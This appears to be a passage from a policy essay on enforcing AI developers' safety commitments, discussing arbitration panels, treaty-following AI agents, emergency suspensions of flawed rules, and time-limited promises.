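No standing tribunal hears disputes about AI safety policies, but the parties could create one when they need it. The arbitrators who ruled against Jamaica sat only for the disputes over its mining levy, and existing commercial arbitration centres can appoint a similar panel if one side refuses to. OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general did something even simpler and named a state court.

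Some researchers hope to rely less on tribunals. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that governments deploy AI agents designed to refuse instructions that would violate a particular treaty. If this worked, a government could not use those agents to break the treaty without replacing or altering them. But someone would still have to decide what the treaty meant in disputed cases, and the article considers special arbitral bodies for this. The proposal also concerns agents that states use, so it would not stop a company from changing its own safety policy.

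A stronger objection is that a mistaken rule may need quick repair. Safety tests go out of date within months, and a required security tool might turn out to have a serious flaw. Waiting ninety days would then prolong the danger. The commitment could allow a developer to suspend such a rule at once if it published its reasons, put a temporary safeguard in place and got the outside panel's approval within a week. The suspension would expire after 30 days unless the panel renewed it. A developer might still present a commercial problem as an emergency, but it would have to persuade the panel. A developer with no such panel could limit the exception to changes that do not affect the model's release date, so that it gained no time by invoking an emergency.

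Stricter exit terms may also lead companies to make weaker promises, a risk that Anthropic's and OpenAI's separate legal compliance frameworks already illustrate. If companies had to give 90 days' notice before changing any sentence in a safety policy, they would probably publish shorter and vaguer policies.

It would therefore be better to apply the strict terms to a few promises that are easy to keep and check. Williams and Freund suggest two that Anthropic could make whatever its competitors do: minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, and board approval before it deploys a model above a certain capability level. Neither requires a company to fall behind its rivals, so the company has less reason to avoid them.

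A developer could limit how long its more burdensome promises last, as Guatemala did when it accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction for five years. For example, it might make a one-year promise to delay dangerous models. It could not weaken the promise during that year, and the promise would still apply in full to any model already being tested when the year ended. The developer could renew the promise if its rivals had made similar ones. The deadline for starting tests would have to apply here too, because otherwise the developer could put off testing until the promise expired.
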